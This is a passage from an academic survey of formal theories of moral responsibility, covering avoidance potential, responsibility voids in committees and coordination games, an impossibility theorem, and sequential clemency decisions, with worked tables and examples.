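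Without the third strategy, all four would have been responsible at seven cows as well. An ineligible option can't be demanded of anyone, but it stays in the game form and still affects who counts as a cause. Feasibility also matters. If the herder thinks that two of the others might also graze only one cow, holding back scores higher than grazing three, and she is responsible again.

Under the pasture argument, "if I don't do it, someone else will" is no excuse. McHugh's (2020) reply to it in *Moral Responsibility* is to let someone else do it and be responsible. But he worries that some people can do a harmful thing with less harm than their replacements would, and he offers Norway's oil industry as a possible example. Similarly, a careful herder who gave up her place to a careless one would improve her own score but leave the pasture worse off.

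### A drive on a Sunday afternoon

Braham and van Hees think that the same argument covers climate change. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) surveys candidate moral principles and concludes that none shows that individuals are obliged to reduce their emissions. The paper's example is driving a gas-guzzling sport utility vehicle on a fine Sunday, only for fun. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that climate change would be just as bad without that drive, but accepts that staying at home may be morally better and that publicly condemning wasteful driving may be justified.

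According to Braham and van Hees, it is no excuse that the climate would have changed anyway. They contrast the Sunday drive with a drive of the same length that takes a woman in labour to hospital. Both produce the same emissions, but only the Sunday driver could reasonably have been asked to stay at home. They add that if pleasure drivers are responsible, governments have a reason to try to change their attitudes, but if they are not, such campaigns burden them unfairly.

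If there is a sharp threshold for climate change, a single drive is probably a cause of it. With billions of people emitting, we can nearly always find a set of other emissions that falls short of the threshold by less than one drive. But this makes almost every emission a cause. Braham and van Hees suggest reducing one's carbon footprint as a way of holding back, yet a driver who halves her emissions may still be among the causes, like the herder with one cow.

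Other critics argue that the drive does make a difference. *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* builds on John Nolt's estimate that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the severe suffering or death of one or two people. That is an expected 0.43 person-hours of serious harm per kilogram of carbon dioxide. A 25-mile drive emits 14.1 kilograms, so it does about six person-hours of expected harm, roughly equivalent to ruining someone's afternoon. This can also be seen as a 1 in 100,000 risk of ruining someone's life. The figures depend on the accuracy of Nolt's estimate, and they use average harm as a proxy for the harm that one more drive adds. The paper defends using the average by arguing that nobody knows where any thresholds lie.

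This argument also changes the state of affairs in question from whether climate harm occurs to how much occurs. Some climate harm will occur whatever any one person does, just as the pasture will collapse. But the total amount of harm is not fixed, and one drive may increase it. If it does, the driver could have prevented some harm, and even van Inwagen's stricter principle would not excuse her.

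Broome (2019), in *Against Denialism*, likewise argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. Part of the argument, as Bakshi (2023) explains in *Against Broome's “Against Denialism”*, is that the atmosphere is chaotic. A drive today will change where typhoons form decades from now and who catches cholera, so some people will die because of it and others will live. Nobody can know which, but on average, adding carbon dioxide does harm.

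Bakshi objects that Broome's argument would also forbid any breath one could comfortably skip. The usual answer is that breathing only returns carbon to the air that plants recently took from it. Bakshi thinks Broome cannot give this answer, but it seems he can, because this carbon adds almost nothing to the expected harm.

Bakshi also objects that staying at home changes the weather too. This is a more serious problem for avoidance potential than for Broome, who can still compare the expected harm of the two choices. If every choice affects which storms form, a driver who stays at home may be a cause of different typhoon deaths. Her options could then have almost the same avoidance potential for typhoon deaths, even though driving has worse expected consequences.

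### When one person's restraint makes things worse

Holding back at least did no harm in the pasture. It can do harm when other people react to it. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, constructs a game called Greta's Dilemma, after the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. One player chooses between farming and making bricks, and the other between mining coal and running a dairy. Each cell gives the first player's earnings, the second player's earnings, and what is left for a future generation:

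| | Second player mines coal | Second player runs a dairy |
|---|---|---|
| First player farms | 100, 101; future gets 2 | 100, 100; future gets 8 |
| First player makes bricks | 101, 100; future gets 0 | 101, 101; future gets 4 |

If both are selfish, they choose bricks and dairy, and the future generation gets 4. Suppose the first player then meets Thunberg and starts to value the future generation's earnings as much as his own. Farming becomes his better choice whatever the second player does. The second player, still selfish, expects this and switches to coal, which earns 101 instead of 100. The future generation ends up with 2. Pretending to be selfish wouldn't help the first player, because the second would expect him to switch to farming at the last moment.

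Basu calls any result below 3 bad and holds only the second player responsible for it. The second player's choice of coal makes the result bad whatever the first player does, while choosing the dairy would have prevented it. The second player is also the only one responsible under avoidance potential.

Before his conversion, the first player is responsible for the fact that the future generation gets less than 8. Making bricks guarantees this outcome, and at a cost of one dollar he could have farmed instead and not been one of its causes. After his conversion he farms, so he is no longer responsible, even though the future generation gets half as much as before. Avoidance potential compares a player's options while taking everyone's preferences as given, so it leaves out the effect of the first player's conversion on the other player.

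In *The Samaritan's Curse*, Basu (2020) describes a game in which the verdicts differ. Two players each choose A, B or C. When they are selfish, both choose B and a poor bystander gets $6. Once both care about the bystander, they choose C and the bystander gets $4. If both chose A, the bystander would get $20. Basu counts anything up to $15 as bad and thinks neither player is responsible for the bad result, because neither could have made it good alone.

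Under Braham and van Hees's rule, both players are responsible if A is eligible. Each player's C guarantees a bad result, whereas switching to A would have left the other player's C as the only cause. But if only one had switched to A, the bystander would have got nothing. So under this rule each player is to blame for not doing something that would have hurt the person they were both trying to help. The only way to avoid this verdict is to declare A ineligible.

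### Deciding what is reasonable

Braham and van Hees deliberately leave eligibility undefined. They want to describe the structure of responsibility, and they presuppose a separate theory of what one can reasonably demand. In the later paper, they assume that every available alternative is reasonable, because the distinction does not affect the theorem they prove there.

Whether the herders are responsible depends on whether holding back counts as an eligible alternative. The formula doesn't determine whether 4 coins out of 9 is too much to ask. The philosopher Baylor Johnson argues that a herder's only reason to hold back alone would be to save the pasture, so she has no reason to do it if the pasture can't be saved that way. Someone who agrees can mark holding back as ineligible and acquit all four herders using the same formula. The formula shows that a herder could have avoided being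 one of the causes, but the dispute is about whether she should have done so when it would have saved nothing.

McHugh raises a similar problem with a family who take a relative off life support after many years in a coma. They chose freely, they caused the death, and they could have kept their relative alive, yet McHugh doubts that we would want to call them responsible. A defender could reply that nobody could reasonably demand that they continue, or that they are responsible but did nothing wrong. Either reply needs a moral view about life support that the measure does not supply. Likewise, *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) shows that some verdicts on committees depend on whether voting against one's real opinion is eligible.

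Braham and van Hees do commit to one substantive moral claim. They compare their account with Peter Singer's principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Both make an exception when the sacrifice would be too great. But Singer's principle applies only to harms we can prevent, while theirs also implies that people should avoid being among the causes of harms they can't prevent. They accept that this makes their view of our duties stronger than Singer's.

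### Choosing the game

The modeller also makes a moral judgement before scoring any options, when deciding whom to include in the game. Braham and van Hees call this the choice of a "moral field". If they included the Queen of England in the game about the unwatered plant, only eligibility could excuse her. Watering one plant is little trouble, so the excuse would have to be that she, unlike the friend, had not promised to do it. Whether the modeller leaves her out or excuses her afterwards, the reason is that she made no promise, and the calculation does not include promises.

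Which strategies the example includes matters as much as which people it includes. The herders can only decide how many cows to graze. Elizabeth Kahn agrees with Johnson that people who share a commons ought to work towards a collective agreement to protect it, and adds that their duty to take reasonable precautions against contributing to harm also requires this. A game that began a season earlier could include the option of calling a meeting. A herder who had kept one cow but never proposed a limit might then be responsible for the collapse after all.

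Braham and van Hees reply that the question often determines which game to use, as when someone asks who is responsible for a committee's decision so far as it resulted from the committee's own deliberations. Otherwise, as with the Queen, they ask the modeller to justify the choice, because they believe there is no morally neutral way to judge responsibility. This is a fair reply, but it means that two people can agree on all the facts and on the formula and still reach different verdicts. In one of their examples, a committee member votes against the decision the committee makes. She may not be responsible if the game begins with the vote, but she may be if it begins when she agreed to serve, because without her there might have been no vote.

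## A committee decision that no member supported: outcomes for which nobody is responsible

A committee can make a decision that all its members oppose. Philip Pettit described such a case in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), and *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) still treats it as a prominent example. Three workers in an employee-owned firm, here called Dora, Emil and Faye, must decide whether the staff should take a pay cut to fund a safety device. They vote on three separate questions rather than on the pay cut itself. A simple majority settles each question, and the pay cut goes ahead only if all three answers are yes.

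| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Is the loss bearable? | In favour of the pay cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | yes | yes | no | no |
| Emil | yes | no | yes | no |
| Faye | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no, but the rules impose it |

Philosophers call this mismatch the discursive dilemma. Pettit imagines that the spouses of the poorer workers complain. Each member can reply that he or she opposed the pay cut and that no member could foresee the procedure's result. Pettit concludes that the spouses "can only blame the corporate group as a whole". If he is right, the pay cut is a responsibility void, an outcome for which no individual is responsible.

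### Voting against one's own beliefs

The members can't excuse themselves by denying that they caused the pay cut. If Dora had voted no on the danger, only Emil would have voted yes, and the proposal would have failed. Emil and Faye could each have blocked it too, so all three count as causes even under the but-for test.

Braham and van Hees therefore ask whether the members had a better option. Voting no on all three questions scores 1, because such a vote can never help a pay cut through. Dora's honest vote scores lower because it can help one through. Suppose she thinks that all 64 combinations of Emil's and Faye's votes are equally likely. Her honest vote makes her a cause of the pay cut in the eight combinations where both colleagues find the loss bearable, at least one of them agrees with her on each of the other two questions, and they don't both vote yes on everything. It avoids this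 in the other 56, so it scores 56/64, or 0.875.

Whether the members are responsible depends on whether voting against their beliefs is an eligible option. If it is, all three are responsible. If they can only be asked to vote honestly, each had just one eligible option and nobody is responsible. Pettit assumes that the members vote as they judge, but Braham and van Hees think he needs to say whether they ought to.

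Braham and van Hees find insincere voting easier to accept when people disagree about values or interests, as when supporters of a hopeless candidate switch to a stronger one. They are more reluctant to accept it on questions of fact, especially if the members sit on the committee as experts. In Pettit's case, whether the device works is a question of fact, but whether the loss is bearable is partly a matter of interests. If insincere voting is acceptable only on the question of the loss, Emil and Faye are responsible because they could have voted no on it, while Dora is not responsible because she did vote no on it.

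Frank Hindriks objects, as Braham and van Hees report, that one can always ask people to vote for what is true, whatever they believe. On his view, if the danger is real and the loss bearable but the device is useless, Dora and Faye are responsible because they were wrong about the device, while Emil, who was right about everything, is not.

The members' other excuse is that they didn't foresee the effect of the procedure. The model rules this out because its agents know the outcome of every combination of votes. A member who didn't know that voting yes on the danger could help cut everyone's pay would have had no reason to vote no.

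In their later work, Braham and van Hees call Pettit's case a normative void, because it depends on a moral rule against insincere voting. An epistemic void depends on justified but false beliefs. Suppose two votes out of three are enough to appoint an unsuitable candidate. Each member votes for him as a protest, certain on good evidence that the other two will vote against him. He gets the job with three votes, and each member is a cause of his appointment. But given what each member believed, a protest vote could not have made her a cause, so its avoidance potential was 1, and she had no better option.

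Braham and van Hees think such circumstances are too peculiar to matter much in committees. They concede that this doesn't settle the question elsewhere, where people often act without any common procedure. (A decision that passes through several stages, such as a petition for clemency, can produce voids as well.)

### Two friends who miss each other

You and a friend agreed to meet but forgot to say where. The only possible places are Grand Central Station and the Café Central, and neither of you can find out which the other will choose. You go to the station, your friend goes to the café, and you miss each other.

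| Where your friend goes | You go to the station | You go to the café |
|---|---|---|
| Station | you meet | you miss each other, and you are a cause |
| Café | you miss each other, and you are a cause | you meet |
| Avoidance potential at even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Avoidance potential if your friend is 70% likely to be at the station | 0.7 | 0.3 |

You are a cause of the missed meeting because your choice and your friend's together guarantee it, and neither does so alone. But if each of you was equally likely to go to either place, neither of you had an option with a higher avoidance potential. So although each of you is responsible for where you went, nobody is responsible for the missed meeting.

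In the case of the two snipers, neither could have prevented the death, given what the other did, yet both are responsible for it. Here, either friend could have prevented the missed meeting by going to the other place, but neither is responsible, because neither had any reason to think that the other place was a better choice.

Now suppose that each of you thinks the other is 70% likely to be at the station. Under the rule, whoever chose the café is responsible, because the station scored 0.7 and the café only 0.3. They would also be responsible at 51% but not at 50%, a difference that hardly anyone could detect. The rule also doesn't distinguish someone who ignored a slight hint from someone who ignored an obvious one.

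Voids can also arise when the odds are uneven. If you think your friend prefers the café, and your friend thinks you prefer the station, you may each go where you expect to find the other. You then miss each other even though you both chose the better-scoring option.

Braham and van Hees argue that some failures to coordinate do more harm than a missed meeting. They cite the economist Samuel Bowles on Indian sharecroppers whose situation resembles a Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Bowles regards their situation as one source of poverty.

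By their own formula, however, a Stag Hunt need not produce a void. Hunting a hare scores 0 because it guarantees that nobody catches the stag. Hunting the stag scores 1 because if the other hunter chases a hare, that alone is enough to lose the stag. The hare hunters are then responsible, unless it is unreasonable to ask them to risk going hungry, as it may well be if they are poor farmers.

Their other examples of what is at stake are the gas leak at Bhopal, the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* and the Volkswagen emissions scandal. If such harms could be voids, culpable managers would escape blame. Decision-makers also have a reason to prevent a repeat if somebody is always responsible for a serious harm.

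### Responsibility for different features of one decision

Responsibility can also fragment, with different people responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees describe an economics department that must choose between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. Suppose the hiring committee has three members and each candidate gets one vote. The chair votes for Ben and breaks the tie, so Ben gets the job.

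| | The department hired a man | The department hired a social choice theorist | The department hired Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, who voted for Ben | responsible | responsible | responsible |
| Member who voted for Alice | not responsible | responsible | not responsible |
| Member who voted for Charlie | responsible | not responsible | not responsible |

The vote for Alice and the chair's vote for Ben together guaranteed that a social choice theorist would get the job. The member who voted for Alice could have voted for Charlie, which would have had a higher avoidance potential for hiring a social choice theorist, but her vote was the best way to avoid hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie had chosen the best way to avoid hiring a social choice theorist, though a vote for Alice would have had a higher avoidance potential for hiring a man.

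The last column depends on what the members believed. Both ordinary members are causes of Ben's success, because either could have broken the tie by switching to the other's candidate. But if each thought the other was equally likely to vote for Alice or Charlie, neither could have made themselves less likely to be a cause by acting differently. In that case, one is responsible for the choice of a man and the other for the choice of a social choice theorist, but only the chair is responsible for the choice of Ben.

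### Why avoiding both problems requires a dictator

Braham and van Hees call a procedure complete if it can never produce a void, and uniform if it can never fragment responsibility. They prove that when there are three or more possible outcomes, any complete and uniform procedure has a dictator, meaning someone who can bring about any outcome she likes, whatever the others do. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between yes and no, because there is only one feature for anyone to be responsible for.

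An agent *backs* an outcome *x* if she chooses the strategy most likely to make her a cause of *x*, which in most elections is a vote for *x*. Braham and van Hees assume that this strategy is also the least likely to make her a cause of *x* not happening. An agent who backs *x* therefore can't be responsible for *x* not happening, because she had no better way to avoid being a cause of it.

If a procedure is complete and uniform, each member is responsible for every feature of the outcome or for none. If Ana is responsible for one feature, then by completeness somebody is responsible for each of the others, and by uniformity Ana is responsible for them too. So if she backs *x* and something else happens, she is responsible for no feature of the result. Therefore, when each member backs an outcome, the result must be one that somebody backed. Otherwise nobody would be responsible for any feature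 of it, which would violate completeness.

The longest step is to show that if a group gets *x* by backing it while everyone else backs other outcomes, the group can force *x* whatever the others do. Roughly, this is because an outsider who could have changed the result would be a cause of some feature of it and would bear some responsibility, but an outsider who backed a losing outcome can't bear any.

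Suppose the smallest group that can force *x* has several members, including Ana. Suppose also that Ana backs *y*, the rest of her group backs *x*, and everyone outside it backs *z*. The outcome can't be *z*, because the outsiders could then force *z*, which is impossible if the group can force *x*. It can't be *x* either, because a smaller group could then force *x*. So the outcome is *y*, and Ana can force *y* on her own.

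Next, let Ana back *x* while everyone else backs *z*. The outcome can't be *z*, because then the others could force *z* while Ana could force *y*, and both can't happen. So the outcome is *x*, and Ana can force *x* by herself, which contradicts the assumption that the smallest such group had several members. So for every outcome, some individual can force it. It must be the same individual for every outcome, because two people who could force different outcomes might both try to do so.

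The assumption about backing, which Braham and van Hees call regularity, is the weakest part of the argument. They concede that it may be hard to establish exactly when it holds. It suits ordinary elections, where a vote that helps a candidate doesn't also hurt her. It fails for the bomb with three switches discussed earlier, where leaving your switch off was likelier to make you a cause of the explosion than turning it on. Regularity would then require that leaving it off be less likely than turning it on to make you a cause of the bomb not exploding. But only leaving it off can do that, since turning it on makes the explosion certain. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every procedure in which one act can contribute to either result, depending on what others do.

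Another limit is that the theorem guarantees a void or fragmentation in some play, which may be one that nobody expects. Suppose three referees judge a paper. A single vote to reject it is decisive. Failing that, a single vote for revisions is decisive, and the journal accepts the paper only if all three vote to accept. Each referee is certain that the others will accept. If all of them do, all three are responsible for every feature of the result, and neither problem arises. If one referee unexpectedly asks for revisions, she is responsible for every feature, while the other two are responsible only for the fact that the journal didn't reject the paper. (Braham and van Hees, who state this rule with letters, have the deviating player choose the option that corresponds to rejection. But her vote would then settle the matter alone, so by the NESS test the others would be causes of nothing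 and there would be no fragmentation.)

The theorem also counts every set of outcomes as a feature, including trivial ones such as hiring a bald man. Braham and van Hees accept that a void about baldness would not matter. They reply that their proof needs only some of these sets, so it is unlikely that all the voids concern trivial features.

### What the Nader voters could not avoid

Braham and van Hees reject dictatorship and want to rule out voids, so they accept fragmentation, despite its drawbacks. Anyone who wants compensation from the hiring committee must decide whether the member who voted for Charlie owes less than the chair, and any answer is open to dispute. People with equal votes may also end up with unequal responsibility. Braham and van Hees think the most serious drawback is that people can be responsible for things that go against their own values, and their example is again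 the Nader voters of 2000.

| Voted for | Bush won | Gore lost | Nader lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | responsible | responsible | responsible |
| Gore | not responsible | not responsible | responsible |
| Nader | not excused, hence responsible | responsible | not responsible |

Nader's supporters would have been responsible for a result they opposed whether they voted for Gore or Nader, and voting for Gore would also have kept them from expressing their views. Braham and van Hees see the same pattern in the French presidential election of 2002. They argue that everyone who did not vote for Lionel Jospin in the first round, including people who voted for candidates to his left, was responsible for Jacques Chirac's eventual re-election.

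The Gore and Nader voters were in a similar position to the two friends. Together they could have defeated Bush, but only if enough of them had voted for the same candidate. If voters had been as likely to unite behind Nader as behind Gore, votes for the two candidates would have had equal avoidance potential for Bush's victory, and neither group would have been responsible for it. The Nader voters' responsibility therefore depends on what they could reasonably expect other people to do. That seems right for a voter who followed the polls, but it means that supporters of small parties will regularly be responsible for outcomes when supporters of large parties are not.

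### Which committee procedures allow voids

If voids are worse than fragmentation, it helps to know which procedures produce voids. Duijf and Van De Putte work this out for committees that, like Pettit's, vote on separate questions and derive the decision from the answers. They treat every vote as eligible, even an insincere one, and assume that members have no idea how the others are likely to vote. Without probabilities they can't calculate scores, so they compare votes under each combination of the other members' votes. A vote maximally avoids a decision if no other vote would do at least as well at preventing it in every case and better in some.

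In Pettit's procedure, a member maximally avoids a yes decision only by voting no on every question. A yes decision needs some yes votes, so at least one member is always responsible for it.

Their example of a procedure that does allow voids is a vote by a committee of three experts on farm policy. They vote on whether a policy would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The government adopts the policy if the committee answers no to the first question and gives the same answer to the other two, so that the policy produces a surplus exactly when society needs one. Suppose all three experts answer that the policy would create no inequality but would produce a surplus that society doesn't need. The government then rejects the policy. If the government should have adopted it, is any expert to blame?

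An expert would not always have done better by denying that there would be a surplus. Suppose neither of the others had predicted inequality, both had said society needs a surplus, and only one had predicted a surplus. Her actual vote would then have created a majority predicting a surplus and led to adoption, while denying the surplus would have led to rejection. No alternative is better in every case, so each expert maximally avoided the rejection and none is responsible for it.

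Duijf and Van De Putte prove that a procedure can leave nobody responsible for a decision exactly when some set of answers maximally avoids that decision but would produce it if every member gave them. They also show that no void can arise if a yes to each question always counts in the same direction. The surplus question breaks this condition, because a yes counts for the policy when society needs a surplus and against it otherwise. Some procedures that break the condition are still free of voids.

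Voids can arise under ordinary rules. Suppose a committee invites candidates who meet all three of its criteria, rejects those who meet none, and discusses the rest at a meeting. A yes on any criterion can move a candidate into or out of the discussion pile, depending on the other two. By the test, every possible vote maximally avoids putting a candidate in that pile, so nobody is ever responsible for that outcome.

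When a simple majority settles each question, a procedure without voids makes a majority of the members, not just one, responsible for every decision. These results do not cover rules that require unanimity on a question, and they may not hold if some votes are ineligible, which was the point in dispute in Pettit's case.

### Two demands that conflict

*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) examines what a measure of responsibility could achieve when there is no committee to redesign. It bases responsibility on how much a choice raises the probability of a bad outcome, rather than on the NESS test, and shows that no measure can satisfy three axioms at once. The first rules out voids by requiring that some person or group bear responsibility for any bad outcome if chance plays no part and a better outcome was possible. The second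 rules out unavoidable responsibility by requiring that everyone have some way of acting that is guaranteed to leave them with none. The third requires that an act count the same in situations the agent can't tell apart.

Their example of a coordination problem shows why. Two vehicles approach each other on a road and will crash unless both move to their own left or both to their own right. Left and right are interchangeable, and the second driver chooses without knowing what the first has done, so there is no ground for giving one of her choices a worse score than the other. The same goes for the first driver. If neither choice makes a driver responsible, a crash leaves nobody responsible. If both choices count against them, the drivers bear responsibility even when they pass safely.

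A related proof replaces the ban on voids with the rule that a choice deserves the full score if it was certain to cause harm and every alternative was certain to prevent it. For the second driver, moving right is such a choice if the first driver has moved left, and moving left is such a choice if the first driver has moved right. Since she can't tell which situation she is in, both of her options deserve the full score in either situation.

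Hiller and colleagues offer a measure for each side of the conflict. Their measure of risk-taking uses the case in which the agent's choice falls furthest short of the best she could have done. Each driver scores 1 whether she goes left or right, so there are no voids, but neither driver can avoid responsibility. Their measure of negligence subtracts the risk the agent would have run even with her safest option. Each driver then scores 0 and can avoid responsibility, but a crash is a void.

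Avoidance potential is like negligence in this respect. An agent can always escape responsibility for any given feature of an outcome by choosing an option with the highest avoidance potential, though here that means missing the meeting.

Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, would rather assign too much responsibility than tolerate voids, though they suspect that the correct measure lies somewhere in between. They also deny that a belief about what other people will do can excuse anyone, because other people have free will. So a friend who went to the station because the other was 70% likely to be there would have no excuse. This stops people from using convenient forecasts as excuses, but it is hard to live by. A motorist stays in her lane because she expects oncoming drivers to stay in theirs, and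 it would be strange to deny her that excuse after a collision.

### Blaming the group

Pettit instead responds to responsibility voids by holding the group itself responsible. He argues that organised groups such as businesses, universities and churches face significant choices, can judge the value of their options and can act on those judgements. He concludes that they can be fully responsible for a decision even when their members have excuses. He also warns that if we exempted groups, people could organise their affairs so that nobody was ever to blame.

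Avoidability gives this reply some support. Whatever we think of insincere voting, the committee as a whole could have refused the pay cut, and the two friends could have met if they had acted as a pair. Hiller and colleagues report a 2018 result by Hein Duijf that a group can be responsible when none of its members is, if the members are trying to cooperate but are unsure how to coordinate. But Pettit's argument covers the firm without removing these other voids, because two friends who forgot to name a place have no procedure for forming a judgement or acting on one, and neither do two strangers on a road.

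Braham and van Hees don't pursue group responsibility, although they allow that their theorem may show the limits of an approach based on individuals. In their 2009 draft, they worry about how to decide who belongs to a group, and about blaming people indiscriminately for what others did. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* goes further and argues that attributing moral responsibility to corporations achieves nothing useful that we couldn't achieve without it, and that it conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

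In Pettit's example, the workers own the firm, so if it compensated the spouses, the money would come from the people whose pay it had just cut. Blaming the firm makes more sense as a demand that it change its rules. If the committee had voted directly on the pay cut, all three members would have voted against it.

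## A clemency petition in two stages: who could have guaranteed a different result

Braham and van Hees ask whether an agent had a better option than the one she took. Many computer scientists who write about responsibility use a stricter condition, under which an agent is responsible only if she had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever everyone else did. This condition produces responsibility voids in procedures much simpler than Pettit's.

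A prisoner on death row in the United States who has exhausted his appeals can petition for clemency. In many states he lives only if both a board and the governor support him. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, set out the possibilities:

| | Governor refuses | Governor grants |
|---|---|---|
| Board refuses | prisoner dies | prisoner dies |
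| Board supports | prisoner dies | prisoner lives |

Suppose the board and the governor both refuse clemency, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. If they decided at the same time, neither could have guaranteed his survival, because the other might have refused anyway. So nobody is responsible for his death. In practice the board decides first, and the petition reaches the governor only if the board supports it. A governor who then refuses is responsible, since granting clemency would certainly have saved the prisoner. But if the board refuses, there is still nobody responsible, because the board could not have been sure that the governor would grant clemency, and the governor could not overrule the board.

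Avoidance potential gives the opposite verdict on the same table. The board's refusal is sufficient for the death whatever the governor does, so refusing scores 0. Supporting the petition scores 1, because if the governor then refuses, the governor's refusal is sufficient for the death without the board's. A board that refuses is therefore responsible, provided one could reasonably have asked it to support the petition. The table matches the one for the two snipers, with refusals in place of shots. Anyone who holds both snipers responsible for the victim's death has the same reason here to think that responsibility does not require the power to guarantee prevention.

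### One culprit, several or none

The two conditions agree about a crash in which Naumov's uncle broke his neck. The uncle braked when a traffic light turned yellow, and a lorry hit him from behind. The lorry was so heavy that it would have hit him whether or not its driver braked, but the uncle could have prevented the collision by driving on. Only he could have guaranteed that it didn't happen, so Jiang and Naumov count him as responsible. He was also the only cause by the NESS test, and driving on had the higher avoidance potential.

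Yet the uncle was trying to obey the law, and most people would sooner blame the lorry driver for following him too closely. Braham and van Hees could excuse the uncle by arguing that no one could reasonably demand that he drive through a yellow light. The lorry driver escapes blame only because the game form starts when the light changes. If it started a minute earlier, the driver could have guaranteed no collision by keeping his distance.

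Sometimes several agents are responsible for the same outcome, which is called diffusion. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, adapt an example of Halpern's in which two factories stand on a river and 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish. Both factories dump all they have, at the same time. Who is responsible depends on how much each had:

| Factory A's stock | Factory B's stock | Responsible under guaranteed prevention | Responsible under avoidance potential |
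|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A and B | A and B, if each thought the other might dump |
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A | A |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | nobody | A and B |

Jiang and Naumov consider diffusion undesirable because each factory can point to the other, creating a "circle of blame". But the verdict itself does not seem wrong when each factory could have saved the fish by holding back.

The top row also shows that guaranteed prevention is not always the more lenient condition. Suppose each factory had good reason to be certain that the other would hold back. Dumping then had an avoidance potential of 1, like the protest votes for the unsuitable candidate, so neither factory is responsible on Braham and van Hees's account. But each factory still meets the condition of guaranteed prevention, because it could have guaranteed that the fish lived.

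Leaving aside such mistaken certainty and options that nobody could reasonably demand, anyone responsible under guaranteed prevention is also responsible under avoidance potential. If an agent could have prevented an outcome whatever the others did, the outcome would not have happened without her choice, so she was one of its causes. The preventing option scored 1, and the option she took scored less because she gave some probability to what the others actually did.

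Changing the order of moves can remove a void. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition whose rules say that a woman and a man from each team must attend the opening ceremony in costumes of the same colour. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, turn up in three different colours, and the organisers disqualify them. If each could see the earlier choices, responsibility would depend on who chose when:

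| Order of choice | Responsible for the disqualification |
|---|---|
| All at once | nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

If Ann chooses first, Bob can match her, and if he doesn't, Charles still can. If Bob and Charles choose before her, only she can guarantee a match. If all three choose at once and every colour is equally likely, avoidance potential leaves a void too, because no colour scores better than another.

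In the clemency case, there is a void whenever the first to decide refuses, whether that is the board or the governor, so changing the order doesn't help. Taking turns also can't remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once, because an agent who could have guaranteed prevention without knowing what the others had done can still do so when she knows.

### Plans that nobody carried out

If the board refuses first, the governor never decides anything. A table still needs an entry for him, which can only be his plan for what he would have done if the petition had reached him. Braham and van Hees's case of the poisoner and the standby shooter shows why this is a problem. The shooter can see in the afternoon whether the other assassin has poisoned the victim, so he has four strategies:

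| Shooter's strategy | Poisoner acts | Poisoner does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot in any case | victim dies | victim dies |
| Never shoot | victim dies | victim lives |
| Shoot only if the victim has been poisoned | victim dies | victim lives |
| Shoot only if the victim has not been poisoned | victim dies | victim dies |

He chooses the last strategy, the other man uses the poison, and he never fires. Under the NESS test, his plan is a cause of the death, so it has an avoidance potential of 0, while never shooting has an avoidance potential of 1. He would therefore be responsible for a death in which he played no part. Braham and van Hees propose correcting this by applying the test only to the moves people made, which would mean he is not responsible.

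Under the same correction, a governor who had privately decided to refuse is not responsible. In the table he is a cause of the death, just as the second sniper is, but in the actual sequence he did nothing. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, gives two reasons for ignoring his plan. Only the governor can tell what he would have done, and blaming him for it would punish a thoughtcrime, whereas criminal law commonly requires a guilty act.

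Hidden plans also make it harder to judge the board, because whether its support would have saved the prisoner depends on what the governor would have done. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, point out that a record of events usually fits several plans. They call an agent's responsibility inexcusable if she had an alternative that would have prevented the outcome and was at least as good at preventing it as what she did, whatever the others planned. When we know only what happened, she counts as responsible if she would be responsible under at least one plan that fits the record.

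On this definition, with the governor treated as part of the board's environment, a board that refuses is inexcusably responsible for the death. Supporting the petition could never have made things worse for the prisoner, and it would have saved him if the governor was willing to grant clemency. This result agrees with avoidance potential but uses no probabilities. The two disagree if the model rules out the governor granting clemency. The board could then have done nothing to save the prisoner, so it is not responsible on De Giacomo and colleagues' definition, although its avoidance potentials are still 0 and 1.

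### Responsibility for leaving nobody responsible

Shi still counts agents as responsible for a result they could have guaranteed to prevent, but she adds a second way of being responsible. Her example is Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison without parole for killing 17-year-old Kim Nees. In 2014 his attorney petitioned for clemency. The state's board could deny the petition or recommend clemency, in which case the governor would decide.

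On Shi's account, an agent is also responsible for an outcome if she *saw to it*. This requires that she could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the move that ruled out the last alternative. A doctor who neglects a dying patient for six days and cures him on the seventh meets the third condition, but he did not see to it that the patient recovered, because the patient might have died in the meantime. A board that denies the petition meets all three conditions, so it is responsible for Beach staying in prison.

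Shi proves that when two agents move in turn, at least one of them is responsible, in one of these two forms, for any outcome that wasn't inevitable. One of the agents made the move that settled the outcome. If at every stage she could have guaranteed that outcome, she saw to it. If at some stage she couldn't, the other agent could have guaranteed the opposite at that stage and is responsible for not doing so.

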